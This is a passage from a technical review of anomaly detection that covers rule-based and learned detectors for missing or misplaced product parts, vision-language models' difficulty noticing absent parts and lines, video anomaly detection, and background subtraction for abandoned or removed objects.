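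A classifier then learns to recognise normal images and each type of violation. Its novelty score is the total probability it gives to the violations. It achieves an AUROC of 94.9% on the real logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO. The classifier can only learn violations that the language model proposed, and Efe and Temizel didn't separately test how well it detects others.

### Written rules

A person can also state the expectation as a rule. LogicAD, which Fučka and colleagues describe in the paper on ObjectCore, uses a vision-language model to describe the image, converts the description into formal statements and passes them to an automatic theorem prover. If the rule is that a bag holds two washers and the description includes only one, the prover finds a contradiction and LogicAD reports an anomaly.

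The prover's reasoning is exact, so errors come mainly from the description. Vision-language models count small, similar objects unreliably, according to *AnomalyClaw* (2026). In a trial of 20 images from MVTec LOCO, asking such a model to list the parts raised accuracy from 55% to 60%, or one more correct answer. LogicAD still reached an AUROC of 76.1% with one normal image, ahead of ObjectCore's 72.5%. However, someone had to write a prompt for each product, and those prompts contained information that the normal image doesn't provide.

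Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SGDB*, use trained networks instead of a description:

1. One network identifies the objects, while another process measures their positions and lengths.
2. SGDB attaches each measurement to one object. If an object has no measurement, it still counts towards the total, and the system records the measurement as unavailable.
3. A program checks the rules. People write the ones about numbers and arrangement, while the normal images supply the acceptable ranges for lengths and other measurements.

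If a measurement *m* should lie between *L* and *U*, its penalty is max(0, *L* − *m*, *m* − *U*) / *b*, where *b* is a scale set from normal images. In one bag, a screw was 428 pixels long, 65 pixels above the allowed range of 196 to 363. In a set of tools, SGDB counted no bolts when the rule required two. Each alarm includes these numbers, so an inspector can check the reason for it.

SGDB's AUROC on the screw bag fell from 98.9% to 85.0% when it used the identifying network's own estimates of length instead of measuring length separately. The full method's average for logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO is 98.2%, which is probably somewhat optimistic because Ji and colleagues looked at the public test images while developing it.

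A rule's reliability also depends on the facts it checks. In one anomalous image of cookies and dishes, SGDB counted the right number of everything and found no violation in any of its nine checks, so it classified the image as normal.

### What people have to supply

| Detector | What people supply besides normal images | AUROC, logical anomalies in MVTec LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| GCAD | Nothing | 86.0% |
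| SALAD | Nothing | 96.5% |
| CSAD | Settings for each product | 96.7% |
| LogiCo | Names of the parts | 96.5% |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | A description, and checks on edited images | 94.9% |
| PSAD | Outlines of the parts in a few images | 98.1% |
| SGDB | Labelled parts in 1,330 images, and written rules | 98.2% |

The two highest-scoring detectors learned from hand-labelled parts. SALAD also improves, to 98.7%, when it uses PSAD's maps. Labelling therefore seems to help by a point or two, though most of these figures come from the detectors' own designers, and small differences between them mean little. PSAD is a better choice than SGDB on this evidence because it needs labels for far fewer images. But its AUROC on structural anomalies is only 91.6%, and it can't explain its alarms the way SGDB does.

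### Changes in lighting and scene

The products in MVTec LOCO sit under controlled lighting in front of a fixed camera. To test the effect of changing these conditions, Efe and Temizel left some test images unchanged, darkened others by 20% to 60%, and shrank others by 5% to 15%, filling in the border. None of these changes adds or removes a part. The table gives the AUROC on logical anomalies.

| Detector | Original images | Mixture of original, darkened and shrunken images |
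|---|---|---|
| CSAD | 97.7% | 68.1% |
| SALAD | 96.4% | 62.3% |
| LogSAD | 89.2% | 73.9% |
| PatchCore | 75.4% | 65.7% |
| Efe and Temizel's classifier | 93.2% | 92.5% |

The classifier in the last row was trained without darkened or shrunken images. SALAD's result slightly overstates its performance, because it used component maps made from the unaltered images.

The losses have different causes. Most of SALAD's loss comes from scores that shift with the lighting and camera position, so one threshold no longer suits every image. When Efe and Temizel scored each condition separately, SALAD's AUROC averaged 85.6%, and a factory could reach that level by setting a threshold for each condition. CSAD reached only 75.0% in the same test, so separate thresholds would help it less.

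Efe and Temizel suggest that the other detectors count any difference from normal images as a sign of an anomaly, while their classifier compares evidence for a normal product with evidence for a violation, and darkening affects both kinds of evidence. They haven't shown that this explanation is correct. Their test also leaves out the noise and uneven shadows that come with real changes in lighting.

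VID-AD, which includes cluttered backgrounds, low light and blur, is a harder test because its photographs show real changes of scene. Ji and colleagues ran several detectors on it. The table gives the detectors' averages over all five conditions for some of the scenes, alongside their MVTec LOCO results.

| Scene | SALAD | LogiCo | SGDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balls | 23.8% | 58.9% | 86.4% |
| Ropes | 43.0% | 31.9% | 88.5% |
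| Cookies | 63.0% | 52.4% | 86.6% |
| Tools | 90.2% | 93.9% | 99.5% |
| Fruits | 99.8% | 99.2% | 93.8% |
| All ten scenes | 69.7% | 70.4% | 93.6% |
| MVTec LOCO, logical anomalies | 96.4% | 94.5% | 98.2% |

SALAD and LogiCo lose about 25 points between the two datasets, and on some scenes they do worse than guessing. The distractions may be only part of the reason, since the rules differ too. The rope scenes, for example, involve reading labels and comparing lengths, which neither detector was designed to do. SGDB has written rules for both, but SALAD and LogiCo beat it on fruits, where it has no such advantage.

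SGDB also raises false alarms on 11.4% of normal VID-AD images, compared with 1.4% in MVTec LOCO. This is partly because each VID-AD threshold is the highest score among only ten normal images, so about 1 in 11 new normal images would score higher by chance.

### Products with several normal versions

A detector must also accept every legitimate version of a product and reject mixtures of them. If bottles of three different juices form a single normal category, a classifier may learn to accept each colour and each fruit label separately, and then pass a bottle of orange juice with a cherry on the label. Efe and Temizel avoid this by automatically sorting the normal images into groups and treating each group as its own category. This raised the AUROC from 92.2% to 97.0% on juice bottles, and from 84.9% to 90.3% on splicing connectors, which come in three sizes.

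Versions are a particular problem for detectors that learn from very few images. ObjectCore works best when its normal images include every version. If the three juices are equally common and someone picks four bottles at random, the chance of getting all three is only 44%. Otherwise, at least one juice is missing from the normal images, and ObjectCore has to compare good bottles of that juice with bottles of a different juice.

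## Do vision-language models notice what is missing?

A detector like LogiCo has to learn from photographs what each product should contain. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, has already learned much of this from the pictures and writing it was trained on. For example, it has learned that airliners normally have engines. But this can cause a new kind of error, in which the model reports engines on an airliner that has none.

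Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*, describe this as a choice between ways of answering. To say how many legs a peacock has, a model can count the legs in the picture, or it can recognise the peacock and recall that birds have two. In symbols,

*p*(answer) = Σₛ *p*(answer | *s*) *p*(*s*),

where *s* is a way of answering and *p*(*s*) is the chance that the model uses it. Suppose a model recalls 70% of the time, counts 30% of the time, and does both perfectly. It gets every ordinary peacock right, so an ordinary test gives it 100%. If someone edits the picture to show three legs, it is right only 30% of the time.

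### Photographs with a part removed

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, tested ten models on 118 hand-picked photographs of familiar objects, each with one expected part removed, such as an airplane's horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail). They made most of the edits with an image-editing model and the rest with an eraser tool, and people discarded any that failed or looked unnatural. The researchers asked each model whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible.

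They also repeated the test with a simulated object detector that always reported not finding the part. In one version, every model got this report before answering. In another, every model answered first, then got the report and answered again.

| Model | Reported the part in the original | Recognised that it was missing | With the detector's report first | With the report after a first answer |
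|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.9% | 75.4% | 72.0% | 82.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.6% | 70.3% | 72.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-4o | 93.2% | 58.5% | 65.3% | 66.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.8% | 58.5% | 72.9% | 76.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93.2% | 57.6% | 64.4% | 64.4% |
| GLM 4.6V | 94.1% | 52.5% | 61.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.9% | 49.2% | 61.9% | 52.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 94.1% | 48.3% | 66.1% | 73.7% |
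| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 95.8% | 47.5% | 64.4% | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.3% | 44.1% | 57.6% | 48.3% |

All ten models found the part in at least 93% of the original photographs but recognised its absence in only 44% to 75% of the edited ones.

The models wrongly described the missing part as either "clearly visible" or "hard to see". Qwen 3.5 Flash answered "clearly visible" for 51.7% of the edited photographs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so for only 16.1%, the lowest rate of any model, but answered "hard to see" for another 39.8%. Claude therefore ranks worst if both answers count as errors, but best if only "clearly visible" does. An inspector might at least treat "hard to see" as a reason to look again.

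The detector's report raised the average score only from 56% to 66% when it came before the model's answer, and to 64% when it came after. A model that simply accepted the report would have scored 100%.

Tools for cropping a photograph, changing its brightness and contrast, or turning it black and white also made little difference. With them, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.2% and Qwen 3.5 Flash 51.7%, while Qwen 3.5 Plus stayed at 48.3%. One model cropped the picture to the airplane's tail, where the stabiliser was plainly missing, and then attributed its absence to the crop.

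Longer reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2. It recognised 65.3% of the missing parts with no reasoning and 57.6% at the highest reasoning setting, though with only 118 photographs this difference could be chance. Its errors also changed. With the highest setting, it wrongly answered "clearly visible" less often (20.3% of answers, down from 26.3%) and "hard to see" more often (22.0%, up from 8.5%).

Guo and colleagues also tested NegAwareQwen, a smaller model given extra training on pictures with missing parts. It recognised only 42.5% of the absences, perhaps because the missing parts in its training pictures were much easier to spot.

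### How two object detectors failed

The researchers gave the same task to two open-vocabulary detectors, OWLv2 and YOLOE. The table shows how often each was right at its usual threshold and at a lower one, chosen to detect more of the parts that were present.

| Detector and threshold | Found the part in the original | Reported nothing when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| OWLv2, usual | 47.4% | 83.8% |
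| OWLv2, lower | 80.5% | 41.5% |
| YOLOE, usual | 8.0% | 97.4% |
| YOLOE, lower | 69.5% | 54.2% |

At their usual thresholds, the detectors seldom marked a missing part as present, but they also missed many parts that were there. Lowering the threshold made them confuse similar things. In one edited picture, OWLv2 correctly found nothing where the drain hole had been but labeled the opening the water comes out of as "drain hole".

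Guo and colleagues conclude that the detectors don't recognise some parts well enough, whereas the vision-language models recognise the parts but report them as present when they are missing. The vision-language models were still more accurate overall. Averaged over original and edited photographs, the least accurate of the ten was right 71% of the time, while OWLv2 reached 66% with the best possible threshold and YOLOE 61%.

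These figures also make the models' tendency to discount the simulated detector look more reasonable. If half the photographs lack the part and OWLv2 doesn't detect it, the chance that it is really missing is 83.8 / (83.8 + 52.6), or 61%. For YOLOE the chance is 51%, so a failure to detect the part is almost no evidence that it is missing. The simulated detector was perfect, but the models were given no way to determine that.

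### Missing lines of text

Language models also have trouble noticing what is missing from text. In *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), a model receives a document and a copy with about a tenth of the lines deleted, and has to list the deleted lines. The documents are poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. Answers are graded by F1 score, which penalises both overlooked lines and wrongly listed ones.

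The best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 71.2%. On the software changes, no model scored above 40.0%. A simple program could do the task perfectly by comparing the two versions line by line.

Added lines were much easier to detect than missing ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted sentences from Harry Potter into poems, three models found nearly all of them, with F1 scores of about 99.5%. The same models scored 73.5%, 32.8% and 30.2% on poems with lines deleted. Some of the difference may come from the choice of Harry Potter, since a sentence about wizards stands out in a poem.

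The researchers suggest that the cause lies in how transformers use attention. Each position *i* in the text has a key, *k*ᵢ, a list of numbers that represents what is there. The network compares a query, *q*, with every key and gives each position the weight

*w*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ / √*d*) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ / √*d*),

where *d* is the length of the lists. An inserted sentence has keys of its own, so a query can find it. A deleted line has no key in the copy. The formula is also a softmax, so all the weight goes to positions that exist.

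To test this, Fu and colleagues marked each gap in the copy with either the words "missing line" in angle brackets or a row of underscores.

| Model | No marker | Underscores | The words "missing line" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 66.9% | 81.3% | 83.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 40.2% | 54.5% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 35.5% | 46.5% | 52.1% |

The improvement from marking the gaps fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause of the difficulty. It would help a person too. GPT-4.1 mini still did badly with every gap marked, so finding the gaps can't have been its only problem.

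A deleted line still has a key in the original document, which the model can also see. The model could in principle look for each original line in the copy, the reverse check that PatchCore lacks. Models that reason at length may do something like this. They often wrote several times as much text as the document contained, and Fu and colleagues suspect that they were reconstructing it. Reasoning brought modest gains, raising Gemini 2.5 Flash from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66.9% to 69.6%.

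The explanation applies less well to photographs. A deleted line of text leaves nothing in its place, but a photograph of an aircraft with an engine removed still shows the bare wing. The model receives features from that part of the picture as it does from any other, so it has something to attend to. The failures in *MissingBench-Verified* therefore probably have another cause.

### Absence or expectation?

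If expectation is the cause, models should also overlook things added to a familiar object. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) found that they do. The researchers added a plainly visible extra leg to images of 91 animals and asked five leading models of the time how many legs each animal had. The models answered correctly 2.1% of the time.

The researchers also altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards by adding or removing an element. The models had answered every question about the unaltered versions correctly. Across all seven kinds of altered picture, their accuracy averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched what common knowledge would suggest. The average includes optical illusions with yes-or-no questions, where guessing gives 50%. Without these, it is about 11%. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%.

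Unlike PatchCore, a vision-language model can overlook an obvious, unfamiliar change if the object as a whole is familiar enough. Removing the background, which makes the object harder to recognise, raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%.

The relevant visual information often seems to reach the model. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the image features that vision-language models compute before the language part processes them, and the classifier got the number of legs right 95% of the time. However, an image editor had added all the extra legs, so the classifier may have learned to recognise traces of editing as well as legs.

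Wang, Wu and colleagues provide better evidence, because they produced their ordinary and altered pictures in the same way. They showed models up to 32 worked examples before each question, such as a five-legged dog with the answer "5". With 16 examples, the largest model, Qwen3-VL 235B, gained 27.2 percentage points in accuracy on altered pictures and 2.9 points on ordinary ones. Examples can't improve a model's vision, so it must already have been able to detect many of the changes. In smaller models from the same family and one other, the examples shifted attention from the word "peacock" towards the word "leg".

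Vo and colleagues had found that examples didn't help. Wang, Wu and colleagues report that the benefit of examples grows with their number and the size of the model. The two groups tested different models, so their results may be compatible.

Relying on expectation is usually a good strategy, which may be why training produces it. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 photographs of airliners shows one with no engines, and that a model's vision misses the engines in 2% of the others. Out of 10,000 photographs, the model will detect no engines in about 201, but 200 of those airliners will have them, so reporting engines anyway is nearly always right. This strategy is poorly suited to inspection, where the purpose is to find the rare exception.

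The leg-counting results show some sign of this trade-off. The examples made Qwen3-VL 235B 29.4 points more accurate on altered animals but 6.3 points less accurate on ordinary ones.

### How strong is the evidence?

Guo and colleagues present *MissingBench-Verified* as a demonstration that the problem exists, not as a ranking of models. It has only 118 photographs, so each percentage is uncertain by up to about 9 points either way. Most of the models' scores are too close to tell apart with that much uncertainty, but the fall from 98% to 44% is far larger than it could explain.

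Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) found similar results in *Seeing What Is Actually There* when they removed an expected part from 160 pictures. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.1% on the originals to 57.7% on the edited versions, and the average for eight models fell from 84.2% to 52.8%.

Editing can leave traces that could affect the results in either direction. A smudge might reveal that something is gone, or it might look like a blurred or half-hidden part. But Vo and colleagues drew their flags and game boards with code, which leaves no smudges, and the models still averaged only 9% on the flags and 2% on the boards.

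The wording of the questions is a more serious concern. In *MissingBench-Verified*, the question names the part, and two of the three possible answers imply that it is there. Sun and colleagues reminded the model of what is normal before asking, so their results show how models behave when pushed toward the normal answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* asked neutral questions, such as how many legs an animal has, and models scored even lower. Leading questions therefore don't create the problem, though they may make it look somewhat worse.

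All these tests direct the model to the part that has changed, which makes them easier in one respect than noticing a missing part without help.

### Newer models

The models in these tests are no longer the best available. Several tests from October and November 2026 include newer models, but they cover simple visual questions in general rather than missing parts.

The most encouraging results come from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which has 544 questions that most people find easy. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average was 85.8% when they had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of each question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. On a question about an absence, several models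 miscounted the coffee mugs in the foreground that had no steam rising from them.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results. It contains 2,876 questions that three people had all answered correctly, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 65.6% of the questions correctly at least once in three tries. On counting, it scored 27.5%, compared with 10.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

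A third test covers things people grasp at a glance, such as whether a car will fit through a gap. According to a Russian news article, *Бенчмарк Humanity's Sixth Sense показал* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 44.6%, compared with 93.1% for people. Overlooked visual details caused 94% of the errors, and faulty logic 5%.

Much of the disagreement comes from how researchers choose questions. Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably, so their scores reflect performance only on the harder questions that remained. Kelly and colleagues also selected for difficulty, but less strictly. A question qualified if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries.

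Newer models would probably do better on *MissingBench-Verified*, but general progress doesn't guarantee it. GPT-5.2 is much stronger than GPT-4o overall, but the two recognised almost the same share of missing parts.

### Vision-language models as inspectors

PatchCore can mark where a product looks unusual, but it can't identify what is wrong. A vision-language model can describe a defect that was not in its training data, such as a bag with only one washer. It also needs very few photographs of the product, and LogicAD used a single normal image. But LogiCo, which learns from several hundred, had an AUROC about 20 points higher on MVTec LOCO, and a factory that makes the same product every day can easily collect that many images.

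Different errors may also matter in a factory. A model can learn from the internet that dogs have four legs, but not how many washers belong in a particular bag. Without a strong expectation about the bag, it is less likely to report a washer that isn't there. But it has to be given the correct number and then count the washers, and counting was GPT-6 Astra's weakest category in *HumanSightBench*. The model scored 83.4% on telling similar things apart, so it may be better at spotting a wrong part than a wrong number of parts.

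Sun and colleagues showed eight models the original and edited pictures together, without saying which was which. Average accuracy on counting rose from 17% to 29%, but on missing parts it fell from 53% to 35%, possibly because seeing the complete object strengthened the expectation that the part would be there. GPT-5 was an exception and improved from 57.7% to 65.0%. A factory using a photograph of a complete product as a reference would tell the model which picture was the reference, and that might change the result.

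Across the test's five question types, close-up views raised GPT-5's accuracy by 4.5 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 11.8, but had little effect on the open models or lowered their accuracy. These close-ups already showed the right part of the picture, whereas an inspection system would have to find it.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had the best result in *MissingBench-Verified*, would still be hard to use on a production line. It recognised 75.4% of missing parts and wrongly reported 5.1% of intact ones as missing. If the same rates held where 1 product in 100 lacked a part, the model would catch 75 of the 100 faulty products in a batch of 10,000. It would also raise 505 false alarms, so only 13% of its alarms would be correct.

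A factory could instead let a specialised detector raise the alarm and use a vision-language model to describe the fault. The simulated-detector experiment suggests that the model shouldn't be able to cancel an alarm. Even after receiving a correct report that a part was missing, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported the part as present in 42% of the photographs.

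## How are unusual events detected in video?

Some events, such as a car driving the wrong way along a motorway, are unusual only because of how they unfold. To detect them, a system has to compare frames over time. Most tests score each frame and report AUROC for frames instead of whole images.

### Predicting the next frame

A detector can learn from normal video to predict what comes next, then flag frames that differ from its predictions. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2017), in *Future Frame Prediction for Anomaly Detection*, introduced this approach:

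1. A network receives four consecutive frames and produces a fifth.
2. Training penalises errors in brightness, edges and motion. To check the motion, a second network estimates how the pixels moved between the fourth frame and the fifth, once for the real fifth frame and once for the predicted one.
3. On new video, the detector measures how well each prediction matches the recorded frame. The measure is 10 log₁₀(*M*² / *E*) decibels, where *M* is the largest possible pixel value and *E* is the mean squared error.
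4. The detector rescales these values so that the worst-predicted frame in each video gets 0 and the best gets 1. Low scores indicate anomalies.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an error of 0.001 gives 30 decibels and an error of 0.01 gives 20. In a video whose frames range from 20 to 36 decibels, rescaling that range to run from 0 to 1 gives a 30-decibel frame a score of 0.63. This rescaling makes the test easier than live use. It needs the whole video in advance, and it gives some frame a score of 0 even when nothing unusual happens.

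The frame-prediction method reached an AUROC of 95.4% on Ped2, which shows a walkway where the anomalies are bicycles and other vehicles. It reached 72.8% on ShanghaiTech, which covers 13 scenes on a university campus. An autoencoder that rebuilt frames instead of predicting them scored 85.0% on Ped2 and 60.9% on ShanghaiTech.

Normal events can be unpredictable too. Liu and colleagues tested this with a simple video of a pedestrian who could turn either way at a crossroads. The predictions were poor for a moment, then recovered once the pedestrian chose a direction. When a truck drove into the scene, the predictions stayed poor for longer.

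Predicting only the next frame may also fail to reveal an anomaly, because very little moves in a twenty-fifth of a second. In an example from *Future Video Prediction from a Single Frame for Video Anomaly Detection* (2023), prediction errors in the next frame did not distinguish anomalies from normal activity, but errors several frames later did. The method predicts from a single frame because a network given several frames of a cyclist can estimate the bicycle's speed and predict its movement correctly, even if it was trained only on pedestrians, and so miss the anomaly.

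### Learning from labelled videos

Another approach is to train the system on examples of anomalies. Marking the start and end of every incident takes a long time, so Sultani, Chen and Shah (2018), in *Real-world Anomaly Detection in Surveillance Videos*, used weak supervision, in which each video has one label that records only whether it contains an anomaly. Their dataset, UCF-Crime, has 1,900 surveillance videos totalling 128 hours. Half are normal, and the rest show 13 kinds of event, such as burglary, fighting and road accidents.

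The method divides each video into 32 segments, and a network gives each segment a score between 0 and 1. Training compares the highest-scoring segment of an anomalous video with the highest-scoring segment of a normal one and minimises

max(0, 1 − maxᵢ *a*ᵢ + maxⱼ *n*ⱼ),

where *a*ᵢ and *n*ⱼ are the scores of segments in the anomalous and normal videos. If the two highest scores are 0.7 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.7. Training reduces it by raising the first score and lowering the second. Over many pairs of videos, ordinary activity gets low scores because it also appears in the normal videos, and the incidents keep high ones. Two smaller terms favour scores that change smoothly and are high for only a few segments.

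The detector had an AUROC of 75.4% on UCF-Crime, compared with 50.6% for an autoencoder trained only on normal videos. Its errors included a false alarm when people gathered in a street to watch a relay race, and a failure to detect a burglar climbing through an office window at night.

The detector LAS-VAD reached 91.1%, according to *Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection with Anomaly-Connected Components and Intention Reasoning* (2026). But its average precision was only 15.6% when it had to name the kind of event and mark when it began and ended. The second figure is more relevant to a security guard who wants to know what happened and when.

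Whether this is novelty detection is also debatable, because UCF-Crime has the same 13 kinds of event in its training and test videos. *A Survey of Single-Scene Video Anomaly Detection* (2020) questions how anyone could collect videos of every possible anomaly in advance. Mumcu, Jones and colleagues argue in *Is Video Anomaly Detection Misframed?* (2026) that the task has turned into recognising familiar actions. A high score on UCF-Crime is therefore weak evidence that a detector would notice a kind of event that was not in its training videos.

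### Asking a vision-language model

Vision-language models can judge video without training on examples of normal or anomalous events. *MoG-VLM* (Dawoud, Zaheer and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to describe individual frames and another to describe short clips. A language model then uses each description to rate how anomalous the event is, from 0 to 1.

Describing every frame would be slow, so the system normally samples one frame per second, increasing to three when movement rises more than 2.3 standard deviations above its recent average. If a frame's description gets a high rating, the system also examines the frames just before it.

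This method works best for conspicuous events. On the UCF-Crime dataset, the AUROC was 94.8% for assault but 59.8% for shoplifting, which involves little distinctive movement. In one road accident, the system missed the brief impact but gave high anomaly scores while the victim lay on the ground.

A user can also name the events to look for. *AnyAnomaly* (Ahn, Jo and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to rate how clearly each short segment shows a named event, such as "bicycle" or "fighting". On ShanghaiTech, the method detected fighting with an AUROC of 98.1%, but running with only 60.1%.

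| Detector | What it uses | UCF-Crime | ShanghaiTech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues' frame prediction | Normal video | – | 72.8% |
| Sultani and colleagues' detector | Videos labelled normal or anomalous | 75.4% | – |
| LAS-VAD | Videos labelled by kind of event | 91.1% | – |
| AnyAnomaly | Names of the anomalies | 80.7% | 79.7% |
| MoG-VLM | General instructions | 84.3% | 79.0% |

AnyAnomaly's overall score on ShanghaiTech comes from a test in which it was given the names of all the anomaly types. It therefore has the same limitation as open-vocabulary object detectors when no one has anticipated an event.

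Some detectors also make little use of the event names a user gives them. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (Song and Lee, 2026) examined LaGoVAD, which is supposed to flag only the events that a user defines as anomalous. On UCF-Crime, it distinguished those events from normal frames with an AUROC of 80.8%, but from other kinds of anomaly with 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. This failure barely affects the usual test score because 96.4% of the test's comparisons involve normal frames. The combined score is 0.964 × 80.8% + 0.036 × 49.9%, or 79.7%.

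On another dataset, a part of LaGoVAD that never received the user's definition of an anomaly scored 84.7% on the usual test, only 1.2 points below the full system. A user who asked for explosions might therefore also get alarms for shootings.

### Normal in one place, anomalous in another

Mumcu and colleagues give the example of a boxing match, where a fight in the ring is normal but a fight in the audience is not. A detector that has learned to recognise fighting will treat both the same way. Location can matter even when the surroundings look alike. People may regularly walk across one patch of grass but never across another, and only someone who has watched that scene would know which.

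Standard tests rarely include events that are normal in one scene but anomalous in another. *Hierarchical Semantic Contrast for Scene-aware Video Anomaly Detection* (2023) had to create such cases by rearranging the ShanghaiTech dataset. It moved videos of cyclists from one scene into the training set, so that cycling was normal in that scene but still anomalous in another. Mumcu and colleagues reviewed 46 papers on video anomalies from major conferences in 2024 and 2025, and none described a detector that learned what was normal at each location.

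Mumcu and colleagues tested detectors on Street Scene, a dataset from one camera above a two-lane road, where the anomalies include jaywalking and illegal parking. Three detectors that relied on general knowledge from pretrained models had scored between 80% and 85% on UCF-Crime, but scored only 49% to 56% on Street Scene. The dataset was hard for all five detectors, but the two that had learned from normal video of the street itself did better, reaching 67%.

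(A fourth general detector, VERA, called every frame normal. Mumcu and colleagues report its AUROC as zero, though the usual convention would give 50%.)

### Moving to a new camera

A detector trained on one scene has the opposite problem, because what it learned may not apply to other scenes. A car is unusual on a campus path but not on a road. The table compares how detectors perform when their training and test videos come from the same dataset and when they come from different ones.

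| Detector | Test | Trained on the same dataset | Trained elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | ShanghaiTech | 84.3% | 59.3% |
| STEAL-Net | ShanghaiTech | 73.7% | 51.7% |
| Nearest neighbour, whole frames | Average of four datasets | 70.4% | 49.9% |
| VQ-VAD | ShanghaiTech | 80.6% | 75.1% |

The first two rows come from Ahn and colleagues. The third comes from Rashidi's *Benchmark AUC Is Not Deployable Reliability* (2026). Rashidi used a deliberately simple detector that compares each frame's features with those of normal frames. Of the four networks that supplied the features, DINOv2 had the highest average when the training and test scenes matched, and the lowest when they didn't. Rashidi concludes that such features describe the camera's view more than the events in it.

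Rashidi also set the threshold to catch 90% of anomalous frames. Even on familiar scenes, the median false alarm rate was then 26,406 frames an hour, or 73% of normal frames at ten frames per second. A guard would probably see a run of flagged frames as one alarm, so there would be fewer separate alarms, but the alarm would be on most of the time.

Weak supervision doesn't solve the problem. A detector in *Structured Evidence Selection for Weakly Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) scored 56.1% when trained on ShanghaiTech and tested on UCF-Crime, and 55.9% the other way round.

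The last row of the table is a partial exception. *VQ-VAD* (2026) describes a detector that learns from people's poses and movements, so changes in background affect it less. It lost only about five points on ShanghaiTech, but on a harder dataset, HuVAD, it scored 57.4% without local training and 65.3% with it.

Some of these losses arise because datasets define anomalies differently. Standing very close to the camera counts as an anomaly in Avenue, a standard dataset, but as normal in ShanghaiTech. No detector could get both right without information about the new scene.

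### Has something been left behind or taken away?

A fixed camera provides a record of how the same place looked earlier. If someone takes a painting from a gallery wall, the bare wall differs from that record. PatchCore has no such record when a part is missing from a product.

Surveillance systems commonly keep this record as a background image and subtract it from each new frame. The simplest version updates every pixel of the background *B* with the new frame *I*:

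*B* ← (1 − α)*B* + α*I*,

where α is a small number that sets the speed of the update. Pixels that differ strongly from the background are called foreground. More elaborate versions store several typical colours for each pixel, which helps with moving leaves or flickering lights.

*Real-Time Deep Learning Method for Abandoned Luggage Detection in Video* (2018) describes a system that looks for stationary objects in the foreground. It removes all the moving pixels, including those of people walking past, and tracks what remains. A trained network then checks whether each stationary object is luggage.

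Subtraction alone can't distinguish an abandoned object from a removed one. A dark suitcase placed on a pale floor changes the pixels from pale to dark, and taking away a suitcase that was already part of the background changes them from dark to pale. Both leave a stationary region of foreground. Tian, Feris and Hampapur, in *Real-Time Detection of Abandoned and Removed Objects in Complex Environments*, use one background model to find both kinds of region, so a further test has to separate them. Several are common:

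- Compare the edges around the region. An abandoned suitcase usually adds a sharp outline that the background image doesn't have. When someone removes a suitcase, the outline is in the background image and not in the new frame.
- Compare the region with its surroundings. After a removal, the exposed floor should match the floor around it.
- Store a picture of the floor when an object arrives. If the region later matches that picture, someone has taken the object away.

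The first two tests assume that the surface behind the object is fairly plain. If someone takes a plain box from in front of a bookcase, the uncovered books add edges to the image, and the system can mistake the removal for an abandoned object. The third test doesn't work for an object that was there when the system started, and a change in lighting can spoil the match if the object has stayed a long time.

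### Why the change disappears

The background model has to adapt, or every change in daylight would set off an alarm. But *An Adaptive GMM Approach to Background Subtraction* (2013) notes that an adaptive model also comes to treat any object that stays still long enough as background.

Suppose the floor has a brightness of 200, an abandoned suitcase has a brightness of 50, and the system ignores differences below 30. After *n* frames, the difference between the new frame and the background is 150 × (1 − α)ⁿ. With α = 0.001 and 25 frames per second, it falls below 30 after about 64 seconds, and the suitcase disappears from the foreground. Removing a suitcase that was part of the background creates the same initial difference of 150, so the system also stops detecting the removal after about 64 seconds.

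A system can keep two backgrounds that adapt at different speeds. *Comparison of Two Methods for Stationary Incident Detection Based on Background Image* (2025) applies this to illegally parked cars, and notes that such methods also suit removed objects. In the suitcase example, a second background with α = 0.01 would adapt in about 6 seconds. Until the slower one catches up, the two backgrounds differ where the suitcase stands, which shows that something has changed and then stayed still. The system has to raise the alarm during that period or save a record of the change.

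A system could also stop updating its model of what is normal while something looks wrong. Dawoud and colleagues do this with their running average of movement, so that a long incident doesn't come to seem normal. If a background image were updated by the same rule, an abandoned suitcase would stay detectable indefinitely, but so would a new bench.

### Events that fail to happen

An event that fails to happen may not change any pixels, whereas removing an object changes some at the moment of removal. If a train doesn't arrive at 9:00, the empty platform looks the same at 9:01 as it did at 8:59, and a network that predicts the next frame will predict it almost perfectly.

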